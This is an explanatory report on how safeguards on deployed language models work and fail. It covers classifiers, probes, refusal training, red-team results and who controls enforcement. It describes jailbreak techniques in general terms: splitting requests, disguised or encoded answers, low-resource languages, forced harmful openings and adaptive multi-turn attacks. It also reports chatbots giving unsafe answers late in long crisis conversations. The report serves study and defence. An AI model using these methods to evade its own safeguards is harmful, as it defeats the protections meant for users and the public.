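# How well safeguards on deployed language models resist circumvention, and who controls their enforcement

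## The safeguards on a deployed model and what counts as circumventing them

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, and then on examples and ratings of good answers, until it can explain a contract, write software or hold a conversation. The developer deploys the model by opening it to users through a website, an app or a connection that other companies build into their products. Some users try to misuse the model, which means using it for things that would harm other people, such as breaking into computers or making a weapon. A safeguard is any measure, inside the model or around it, meant to stop a deployed model from helping with misuse.

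Developers use several safeguards at once because each of them sometimes fails. This approach is called defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research by an international group of experts, describes it as several independent and overlapping layers of protection, so that when one fails the others still work. The report compares it to controlling infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing are each imperfect but together cut the risk substantially. Safety researchers often picture the layers as slices of Swiss cheese, with harm getting through only where the holes line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) credits that picture to a 2000 paper by the psychologist James Reason, and contrasts defence in depth with the search for one extremely dependable technique, which nobody has found.

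An earlier update in the same series, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), arranged the layers by stage: training, classifiers and other barriers at deployment, monitoring of the model in use, and finally society's capacity to resist or recover from harm. For example, someone who has extracted dangerous biological advice from a model still needs the reagents, and a supplier can refuse to sell them. The scheme depends on the layers being independent, because a weakness common to all of them could let the same attack through every one.

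### One request, step by step

The administrator of a company's web server might read about a newly published software flaw and ask a model whether it affects her machine, giving the version number and part of the configuration. She needs the answer to fix the server, but an intruder looking for weaknesses in someone else's server might write nearly the same words. Such requests are dual use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes, and they are common in security work. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, called this a dilemma at the heart of AI security.

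Developers differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards. The US company Anthropic has published a fair amount about the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and its successor, Fable 5.1, so the administrator can be one of Anthropic's customers.

Before a user types anything, an account check determines whether they may have an account and which version of the model they can use. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists creating an account from an unsupported location among the grounds for a ban. Fable 5.1 is open to the general public, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, is available only to people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. The check can shut out a legitimate user, limit a security professional to the more restricted public version, or admit someone with a clean record and bad intentions. It also depends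 on what the company knows about its users. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had no reliable way to establish nationality in real time and suspended the model for everybody, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

**The request screen.** A classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system, now judges whether to block her question. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, Fable 5 does this in two stages: a first check examines the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing the text), and a classifier then makes the final decision on whatever the first check flagged. Saying that the screen comes "before the model" is therefore slightly simplified, because the model has already begun to process the question.

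Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Patching, fixing flaws that somebody has already identified and asking about historical flaws are benign, and the classifier should let these requests pass. Scanning publicly accessible systems, or finding flaws that other tools can also find, is low-risk dual use; many of these requests pass, but the classifier still blocks a large fraction. Developing an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to break in, is high-risk dual use, and Fable 5 blocks it even though professional testers do it every day with permission. Ransomware and similar requests are prohibited. The administrator's question fits best in the benign group, but a small change could move it to another. If she asked the model to scan the server from outside, the request would be low-risk dual use, and if she asked for a working exploit to convince her manager that the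 flaw is real, it would be high-risk dual use.

The classifiers may block even the benign version of her request. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless so that they miss fewer harmful ones, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. If her wording puts the request within that margin, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable (a fallback), and the system notifies her. At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks and covers users who never mention security, so someone who administers servers all day should expect to trigger the safeguards more often.

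A harmless request that a safeguard blocks is a false positive. A common cause, described in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026), is that some detectors react to suspicious vocabulary and flag innocent sentences that contain a trigger word. Akinrele and Gowda also point out that most real requests are harmless, so even a modest error rate blocks many of them. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a screen catches all 100 but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It then blocks 9,999 harmless requests, which are about 99% of everything it blocks. Loosening the screen would block fewer harmless requests but let some harmful ones through.

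Published figures on false positives need some care because the meaning of the term varies. In its account of Fable 5's classifiers, Anthropic applies it to any benign request that the classifier blocks, including those in the safety margin. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but there the term covers only blocked uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". This definition excludes harmless questions that the company chose to block, although the administrator cannot tell whether a block was intended.

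**The model's own decision.** If the question passes, the model may still decline to answer, because part of its training teaches it to refuse harmful requests. It can refuse too much, for example by lecturing the administrator about hacking, or too little. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 found that it rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It also accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5, another Anthropic model. The statement "This is my server" is a claim of this kind.

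**The answer screen.** Classifiers also check what the model writes. This catches dangerous answers to innocent questions, for example if the model explained the flaw to the administrator and then added attack code she had not asked for. However, a screen may cut off a good explanation because it contains the technical detail that makes it useful. A screen that checks one answer at a time also has little evidence of harm when a user has split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes this tactic among the known ways around safeguards.

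Anthropic requires all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar capability to be kept for 30 days, including traffic that reaches them through other companies' services. It says the purpose is to detect new jailbreaks and attacks that run across many requests, and to find false positives. It also says that it will not train models on the data, that it logs every time a person looks at it, and that it deletes almost all of it after the 30 days. An administrator who gives one of these models her server's configuration therefore has a copy of it stored on someone else's computers. If an attacker spreads requests over more than 30 days, the earliest ones may be deleted before the attack is detected.

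Finally, software and staff review past use for patterns of misuse, and the company may warn, suspend or ban an account. This review happens after the model has answered, so it can limit repeated misuse but cannot retract the answers already given. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that monitoring users sometimes hinders legitimate safety research, and that some forms of misuse are difficult to detect.

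Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) states that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. A little over one appeal in ten succeeded, and the company reversed fewer than four bans per thousand. Neither number is an error rate, because some people banned by mistake will not have appealed, and the grounds for a ban include breaches of regional and commercial terms as well as dangerous requests.

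### Failure and circumvention

A safeguard can fail without anyone trying to defeat it. Anthropic distinguishes between cases where its classifiers miss dangerous content and cases where a user deliberately tricks them. Only the deliberate case is circumvention. A jailbreak is a way of using a model that gets past its safeguards.

The same weakness can cause a safeguard to fail in ordinary use and allow someone to circumvent it deliberately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies that found chatbots are more likely to do something harmful in languages that made up little of their training data. If a speaker of such a language asks a question in good faith and receives dangerous advice, the safeguard has failed without being circumvented. Someone who chooses the language because the safeguards are weaker in it is using a jailbreak. The developer has to make the same repair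 in either case, but it has reason to punish only the person who used the jailbreak.

Intent is hard to infer from a log, however. If the screen blocks the administrator's question and she rewords it until it goes through, as most people would, her log will look similar to that of someone searching for a gap in the screen. In Anthropic's scheme, her success would be at most a minor jailbreak, one that obtains something within the safety margin that is very unlikely to be harmful. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviours. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, because an attack usually takes several different steps and one such technique may work for all of them.

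How much a jailbreak matters also depends on uplift, meaning how much the model adds to the tools and knowledge already available to a user. Uplift changes as those tools change. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, when the example assumes nothing else could, the uplift would have been large. A jailbreak that gets a model to find the same flaw today provides none, because every scanner detects it.

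People disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Soon after Fable 5 was released, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of what they said was useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives from the model. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and provide meaningful assistance. The objection has some force, since screenshots don't establish how much the answers add to an ordinary web search. But the spokesperson's definition is narrower than Anthropic's written one, which covers any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards and allows for minor cases. The broader definition seems preferable because it separates whether someone bypassed the safeguards from how serious the bypass was, and outsiders can at least test the first.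 Under the narrower definition, the developer decides both which safeguards are core and whether anyone has bypassed them.

### Who enforces

"Enforcement" can mean any of at least five powers: writing the rule, setting the threshold, running the safeguard, punishing violations, and ordering a change or a halt. A developer that serves its own model usually holds almost all of them.

Anthropic writes the Usage Policy, which sets out what its customers may not do, and it defined the four groups into which the administrator's question has to fit. Legislation supports some of this. The company maintains a separate compliance framework for regimes such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which cover how developers assess and reduce severe risks.

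The threshold is separate from the rule and can matter more to an ordinary user. Widening the safety margin blocks more of the administrator's questions without making any of them more harmful. Anthropic sets the margin and can widen or narrow it. Fable 5 originally passed most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, but Anthropic later moved the boundary so that far fewer benign biology requests trigger the classifier, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Anthropic changed a rule, rather than a threshold, when it allowed all Fable 5.1 users to search source code for vulnerabilities, which it had partly restricted on Fable 5.

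Anthropic also runs the classifiers and imposes the penalties, and an administrator who disputes her ban must appeal to the company's own Safeguards team. Anthropic does report some cases to outside bodies. In the first half of 2026, it sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for material on the sexual exploitation of children.

The developer also normally decides whether to change a safeguard or withdraw a model. Of the five powers, this is the only one that a government has visibly exercised itself, through the export controls that led to Fable 5's suspension in June 2026.

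## Training a model to refuse, and why refusals give way

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Of the safeguards that the administrator's question had to pass, it is the only one that developers build into the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes. A model that has only learned to predict text has little tendency to refuse. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to two small models, Llama-2 and Gemma. Without safety training, Llama-2 complied with 69% of the instructions and Gemma with 85%. With it, Llama-2 complied with none and Gemma with 2%. The training therefore works well against people who ask directly, but it works much less well against people who look for a way around it.

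### How the training works

The simplest method is to train the model on requests paired with good answers written by people, including refusals of harmful requests, which makes it more likely to answer in the same way. In a second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes answers, people rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Bengio and colleagues point out that these ratings can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete, and that researchers have begun giving raters tools to help them find errors.

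Raters need a standard, so developers write principles or policies that describe acceptable answers. Another AI model can do some of the rating by checking answers against these. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they invent attacks on the model and train it to refuse them.

With these methods, the model learns the policy only indirectly, from the answers that raters prefer. OpenAI taught its o1 and o3 models the policy more directly, with a method called deliberative alignment, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, receives a request along with the relevant policy and an instruction to consult it. A second model, which also has the policy, discards the examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the reasoning model on the remaining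 reasoning and answers, but removes the policy from the request, so that the model learns to recall the policy and reason about it unprompted.

The o3 model still made a binary choice between complying and refusing, which Yuan and colleagues found brittle when the user's intent was unclear. They asked o3 for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material in two wordings. It answered the more neutral version in full and refused the other, and a refusal that depends on wording does little to protect the information.

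For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore trained the model to consider whether its answer is safe more than what the user seems to intend, an approach it calls safe-completion. The model can answer in full, give general guidance without operational detail, or refuse with a reason and alternatives. If the administrator asked such a model for a working exploit, it might explain how the flaw works and how to confirm the patch is installed, but leave out the attack code. The model should still refuse a user who states a harmful purpose, even if the information is general enough to be allowed otherwise.

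During training, each answer receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

A seriously unsafe answer gets a safety score of 0 and no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it gets little reward. The model gets more if it explains the refusal and suggests an alternative.

Yuan and colleagues tested this on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. They compared two versions of a model that differed only in safety-training method. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on the others. Comparing o3 with GPT-5 gave a similar pattern, and the remaining unsafe answers were less severe. Because the requests came from ordinary use, the test is better evidence about ambiguous questions than about determined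 attackers.

Other researchers want to keep refusals but make them more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method that steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests the model refuses.

### Conflicting aims and gaps in coverage

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for why safety training fails and tested them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, then leading models.

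Wei and colleagues called the first explanation competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a request for which these aims favour different answers. They traced the conflict to the training objective of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model on which GPT-4 built. That objective rewarded answers that people rated highly, but it also penalised the model for moving away from its original behaviour and for becoming worse at predicting ordinary text. Safety therefore competed with these other terms, and a larger model trained in the same way would have the same conflict.

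To check this, they built attacks around such a conflict. When they removed or reversed the conflicting element but kept the rest of the request, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. This is good evidence that the conflict mattered, although they could test the explanation only from outside, without access to the models' parameters or training data.

Safe-completion reduces the conflict between helpfulness and safety but doesn't end it. The reward is the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score. Suppose a detailed answer that slightly violates the policy scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety, while a fully safe alternative scores 0.5 and 1. The rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, so training favours the answer that breaks the policy. Greater helpfulness can offset a lower safety score unless that score is zero, so the outcome depends on how strictly the developer scores borderline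 answers.

Wei and colleagues called their second explanation mismatched generalisation. A model learns from an enormous range of text, but its safety training covers a much smaller range of situations. The model can therefore understand and answer some requests that look unlike anything it learned to refuse. This explanation fits the weaker protection in languages that made up little of a model's training data.

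Greater ability can widen the gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow requests written in a certain text encoding, so nobody could misuse it that way. GPT-4 followed them, with fewer safeguards. Wei and colleagues concluded that more data and larger models would not solve the problem, because each new ability also needs safety training. They argued that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which is also a demanding standard for the small classifiers around a model.

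Attacks based on the two explanations succeeded on over 96% of the harmful requests in the study, including all 32 in a set drawn from the developers' own red-teaming (authorised attempts to break safeguards). Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success and did not grade its accuracy. These figures are for models from 2023. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack in the study, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, but an adaptive attack, one adjusted to the defence it faces, still succeeded on all 32 red-teaming requests.

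Developers have since improved adversarial training, but Bengio and colleagues reported in late 2025 that attackers still routinely found new attacks that worked on new models. They also described removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. This approach seems to work better for complex tasks such as weapon development than for simple ones such as writing offensive text. However, it is hard to find every harmful document in such a large collection, and removing dual-use material would also make the model less useful to people like the administrator.

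### The first words of an answer

Qi and colleagues found another weakness, which concerns where in an answer safety training has its effect. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Refusals tend to start in the same few ways. On the 330 harmful instructions, the safety-trained Llama-2 began its answer with one of two stock phrases 96% of the time.

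Much of the models' safety turned out to depend on these openings. When Qi and colleagues made the versions without safety training begin their answers with a refusal phrase, the most effective phrase cut harmful answers from 69% to 2% for Llama-2 and from 85% to 1% for Gemma. A model trained on a great deal of ordinary text can already continue a refusal once it has begun. Safety training can therefore get good results by changing only the first few tokens of an answer, which Qi and colleagues called shallow safety alignment.

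To find out whether real training takes this shortcut, they compared the trained and untrained versions of each model along the length of a harmful answer. At each position, both versions assign a probability to every possible next token *w*. If these probabilities are *p*(*w*) for the trained version and *q*(*w*) for the untrained one, the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart they are:

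*D* = Σ *p*(*w*) log [*p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*)]

The divergence is zero when the two versions make identical predictions. For both models, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Safety training had changed how the answers began but had left the models' predictions further into a harmful answer mostly unchanged.

The training methods help to explain this. People who write example answers don't write ones that start to help with a crime and then stop. In the rating stage, a model that has learned to refuse at once almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it is rarely penalised for what would follow one. If something makes the answer begin without a refusal, the model has had little training in returning to one. When tests supplied the start of a harmful answer, the chance that the safety-trained models would continue it rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied part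 grew longer. The same weakness helps to explain why a small amount of further training can remove a model's refusals.

Qi and colleagues then trained a model on the missing kind of example, in which an answer starts harmfully and turns into a refusal. This often made the model more resistant to several common attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) later compared a method of training in stages with a standard method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Across three models, the staged method suppressed harmful text about 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens and improved resistance to attacks that get past the opening. The measurements stopped at 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph, but a dangerous technical answer could run to several pages.

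A model's internal activations may also show signs that an answer is harmful even as the model continues writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined these activations partway through harmful answers and found that the signs became easier to detect as the answer went on. They were clearest when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn, and much weaker in the words the model was writing. This suggests that shallow alignment is more a failure to use information than a lack of it, and that a developer could check an answer again while the model is still writing.

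Safe-completion might extend safety training past the opening words of an answer in some cases, because it scores the whole answer and a dual-use answer can become unsafe at any point. It probably helps less with openly harmful requests. If the model always refuses those immediately, training still has no harmful continuation to penalise.

### Long conversations

The length of a conversation can also affect whether refusals hold. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards. The post followed reports of people who had used ChatGPT during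 acute crises, some of which led to lawsuits.

Nobody in this example is trying to defeat the safeguard. OpenAI did not explain the cause, but mismatched generalisation is a plausible one if safety training consisted mostly of short exchanges. Competing objectives may also contribute, since a longer conversation gives the model more text to stay consistent with.

OpenAI has since changed both the training and the surrounding system. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) described work with more than 170 clinicians, who wrote ideal answers, rated the model's responses and gave advice. OpenAI also built a new test from difficult long conversations and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable on it. Such conversations are hard even for experts to judge, and the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of ratings.

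OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported further training on risks that become clear only gradually. It also introduced safety summaries, short notes that a separate model writes about earlier warning signs so that ChatGPT can consider them in a later conversation. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. Within long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others.

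OpenAI reported these improvements without starting rates, so they do not show how often the model still fails. They also can't be on the same scale as the earlier result, because a score of 95% cannot rise by half. The work covers self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI said only that it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

An attacker can use a conversation more deliberately by changing approach after each refusal. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested this for the networking company Cisco on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, all released before Fable 5. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts. They also made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations, which had no fixed number of turns and let the attacker adapt from one message to the next.

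The attack success rate, meaning the share of attempts that got what the attacker sought, ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks. These are some of the results, rounded to whole percentages:

| Model | Single prompt | Multi-turn attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
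| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

Cisco counted an attempt as a success if it met the attacker's objective under Cisco's definition. This yes-or-no label does not measure whether the answer was accurate or would have helped anyone cause harm. The tests also included profanity and hate speech, and Cisco chose some prompts because they were likely to succeed. An 88% success rate is therefore not the chance of obtaining instructions for a weapon, or of an ordinary user receiving a harmful answer.

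Conley and Chang tested the models alone, so their results do not describe finished products with system prompts (standing instructions from the company that built the product), content filters or other controls. In July 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cisco researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The article's main figure, 88%, matches the highest rate in the May study and should not be read as the failure rate of those companies' full systems.

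The tests behind the two columns probably differed in what the attacker asked for and how, as well as in length, so the difference in results may not be the effect of a longer conversation. All three of Amazon's Nova models did much better in the multi-turn test. Extra turns alone should not make the same attack less successful, because an attacker can always stop after the first. The results still show that a good score against single prompts is a poor guide to how a model holds up against an attacker who adapts.

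The two Grok results are easier to compare because Conley and Chang used the same model and tests and changed only whether the model reasoned before answering. Turning reasoning on halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks. This fits OpenAI's argument for having a model reason about a policy first, although the comparison covers only one model and does not show what the reasoning contained. A company that turns reasoning off for speed may also weaken a safeguard without knowing it.

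### Why developers still train models to refuse

Refusal training adds no computation when the model is in use, unlike a classifier, which has to run alongside it. The model writes a refusal instead of an answer. The exception is a model that reasons about a policy first, since that reasoning takes some computation.

The training is also part of the model, so the model still refuses if another company hosts it without the developer's classifiers or someone downloads a copy, at least until somebody trains the refusals away. Account checks and screens protect only the service where a company runs them.

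Cisco concluded from its tests that protection has to move outside the model, into filters and monitoring. Cisco sells such a product, AI Defense, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the high attack success rates do support using outside safeguards. The choice of model also matters a lot. Under the conditions of Cisco's multi-turn test, a filter behind Nova 2 Lite would have about a tenth as many successful attacks to catch as one behind Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off.

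## Classifiers and internal probes that screen requests and answers

A classifier screens a model's inputs and outputs without changing the model, so when a new kind of attack appears, the developer can retrain the classifier alone. Anthropic has published the most detailed account of such a system, its Constitutional Classifiers, which it first described in early 2025 and rebuilt a year later. It first built them to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 follow the same design.

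### From written rules to a working screen

The process starts with a constitution, a written list of rules about what the classifier should block and allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for chemical weapons in which the harmful categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless ones include listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. Without the harmless categories, a classifier tends to block anything that resembles the subject.

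A language model that Anthropic has trained to be helpful but not to refuse then writes requests in every category, with harmful and harmless answers to them. Software creates more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model invents new attacks. Contractors supply ordinary harmless requests. The developer gets a large labelled collection without waiting for real attacks, and can cover a new danger by editing the rules and running the process again. Anthropic did this in August 2026, when it narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier.

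Anthropic trains two classifiers on the collection. The request classifier reads the whole request before the model answers. The answer classifier works while the model is writing, and after each token it estimates

*p*(*y* = 1 | *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ)

which is the probability that the complete answer will be harmful (*y* = 1), given the first *k* tokens. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. This design lets people read an answer as it appears, which they expect from a chatbot, but it also means that the user keeps whatever appeared before the stop. The classifier therefore has to anticipate harm. In training, every position in a harmful answer carries the label "harmful", including an innocent opening.

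### The 2025 tests

Anthropic tested two versions of this system, and their results are easy to confuse. The first was a prototype that prioritized robustness above all else. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack it, 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, based on usage logs (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), which is why Anthropic usually gives the figure as "over 3,000".

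None of the 113 reports that participants submitted answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. The most successful participant matched the unprotected model's detail on six questions. Some of the higher scores came from weaknesses in the grading, which credited very long answers and answers to questions that participants had reworded until they were nearly harmless. However, the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, so no company could have sold it to the public.

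Sharma and colleagues used the best participant's result to show why partial success may be of little use to an attacker. If making a weapon takes ten independent steps, and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They called this an illustration, not an estimate. With a universal jailbreak, the steps would no longer be independent.

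A programming error explained the one report that seemed to show a completely successful attack. The software around the answer classifier had let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier correctly flagged the text.

The second version used smaller classifiers, a longer list of harmless categories and new thresholds, and it covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic tested it with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% against Claude with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise on questions about chemistry. Running the classifiers increased computation by 23.7%.

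The 4.4% figure comes from a fixed set of attacks. Some specifically targeted classifiers, but none could adapt when blocked. People could adapt their attacks in a public challenge that Anthropic held in February 2025, which had eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. No one got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

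Anthropic pointed out two conditions that had helped the attackers. They learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also did not change the classifiers during the week, when in practice it could have updated them or investigated users who kept triggering them. Both points are fair, though the first applies less to an attacker with enough training to judge an answer by reading it.

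### Judging the request and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack, found in later testing, that the 2025 design was bad at catching. In one, the harmful request arrives in scattered pieces, none of them harmful alone, and the model puts them together. In the other, the model disguises its answer so that it looks innocent to anyone who has not read the request. Both exploit the separation between the two classifiers, which means the answer classifier judges the answer without seeing the request.

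These disguises make the model's answers less accurate, because the model has to process the disguise as well as the question. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect with a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of them correctly, but its score fell to 32% and 49% under two such attacks. A person who gets past the classifiers this way may therefore receive bad advice. But the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

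Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier. It first reads the request alone, then reads the request and answer together as the model writes. A coded answer is easier to recognise next to the request that set up the code, and a scattered request often becomes recognisable once the model starts to assemble the pieces. The new classifier needed no special training, because they used the existing type of request classifier and gave it the answer as well.

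The drawback was the cost, which rose by half because a larger classifier now had to read every answer.

### A cheap probe in front of a costlier classifier

Most exchanges are plainly harmless, so checking all of them closely wastes computation. A cascade reduces this waste. Its first stage uses little computation to screen every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a more accurate second stage. The first stage can flag many harmless exchanges by mistake, since users notice only if the second stage flags them too. In an early version, the first stage was a small classifier that passed on about 10% of traffic.

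The final version has a probe as its first stage. A probe uses the activations that the model has already computed while processing the text. In its simplest form, it multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant and σ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much computation a probe and a separate classifier need, using Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

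Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training, because a probe that reacts to each token separately would raise the alarm over a single odd word. They also changed how mistakes are penalised in training, so that the probe could rate an opening as harmless even when the answer later became harmful. Both changes made the probe better at catching attacks.

In a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

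*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

Each *z* is a log-odds score, where zero means a 50% chance of harm and a positive number means a higher chance. Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 2, or an 88% chance of harm, and the classifier gives it −3, or about 5%. The combined score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, or about 44%. With a threshold at zero, the exchange would pass, although the probe alone would have blocked it.

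Combining a probe's score with a separate classifier's helps because the two tend to make different mistakes. On attacks collected from red-teaming, their scores agreed less than those of two separate classifiers. The probe and classifier together also caught more attacks than the two classifiers did, and used less computation.

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one high-risk jailbreak, which Cunningham and colleagues defined as one that gets answers to more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. It took 30 hours to find. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. The four systems compare as follows:

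| System | Red-team attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate request and answer classifiers (2025 design) | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

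Screening now takes much less computation. Anthropic says the final system uses roughly 1% as much as the model it protects.

The gain in robustness is estimated from a small number of jailbreaks. If the final system were no better than the 2025 design, chance would still produce a result this favourable about 15% of the time. There is stronger evidence that judging the request and answer together helps. The last three systems all do this, and together they had 8 high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the earlier rate. If this made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large only about 5% of the time. Even this calculation assumes the attempts are comparable, but the models, some of the questions and the rewards changed between tests.

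Whether testing finds a universal jailbreak also depends on who the testers are. Participants in the reward programme did not find one that worked fully against the third system in the table, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic's claim about refusals also needs correcting. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, based on the 0.38% rate from 2025, an uncertain figure from 5,000 conversations. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the 2025 design on real traffic, its refusal rate was 0.073%. Against that rate, the drop is about a third. The two systems in between refused less than the final one.

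### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to tell apart from harmless ones because many look like defensive work and some look like ordinary programming. The probes read only the request, not the answer. The research informed the probes that Google now runs on public versions of Gemini.

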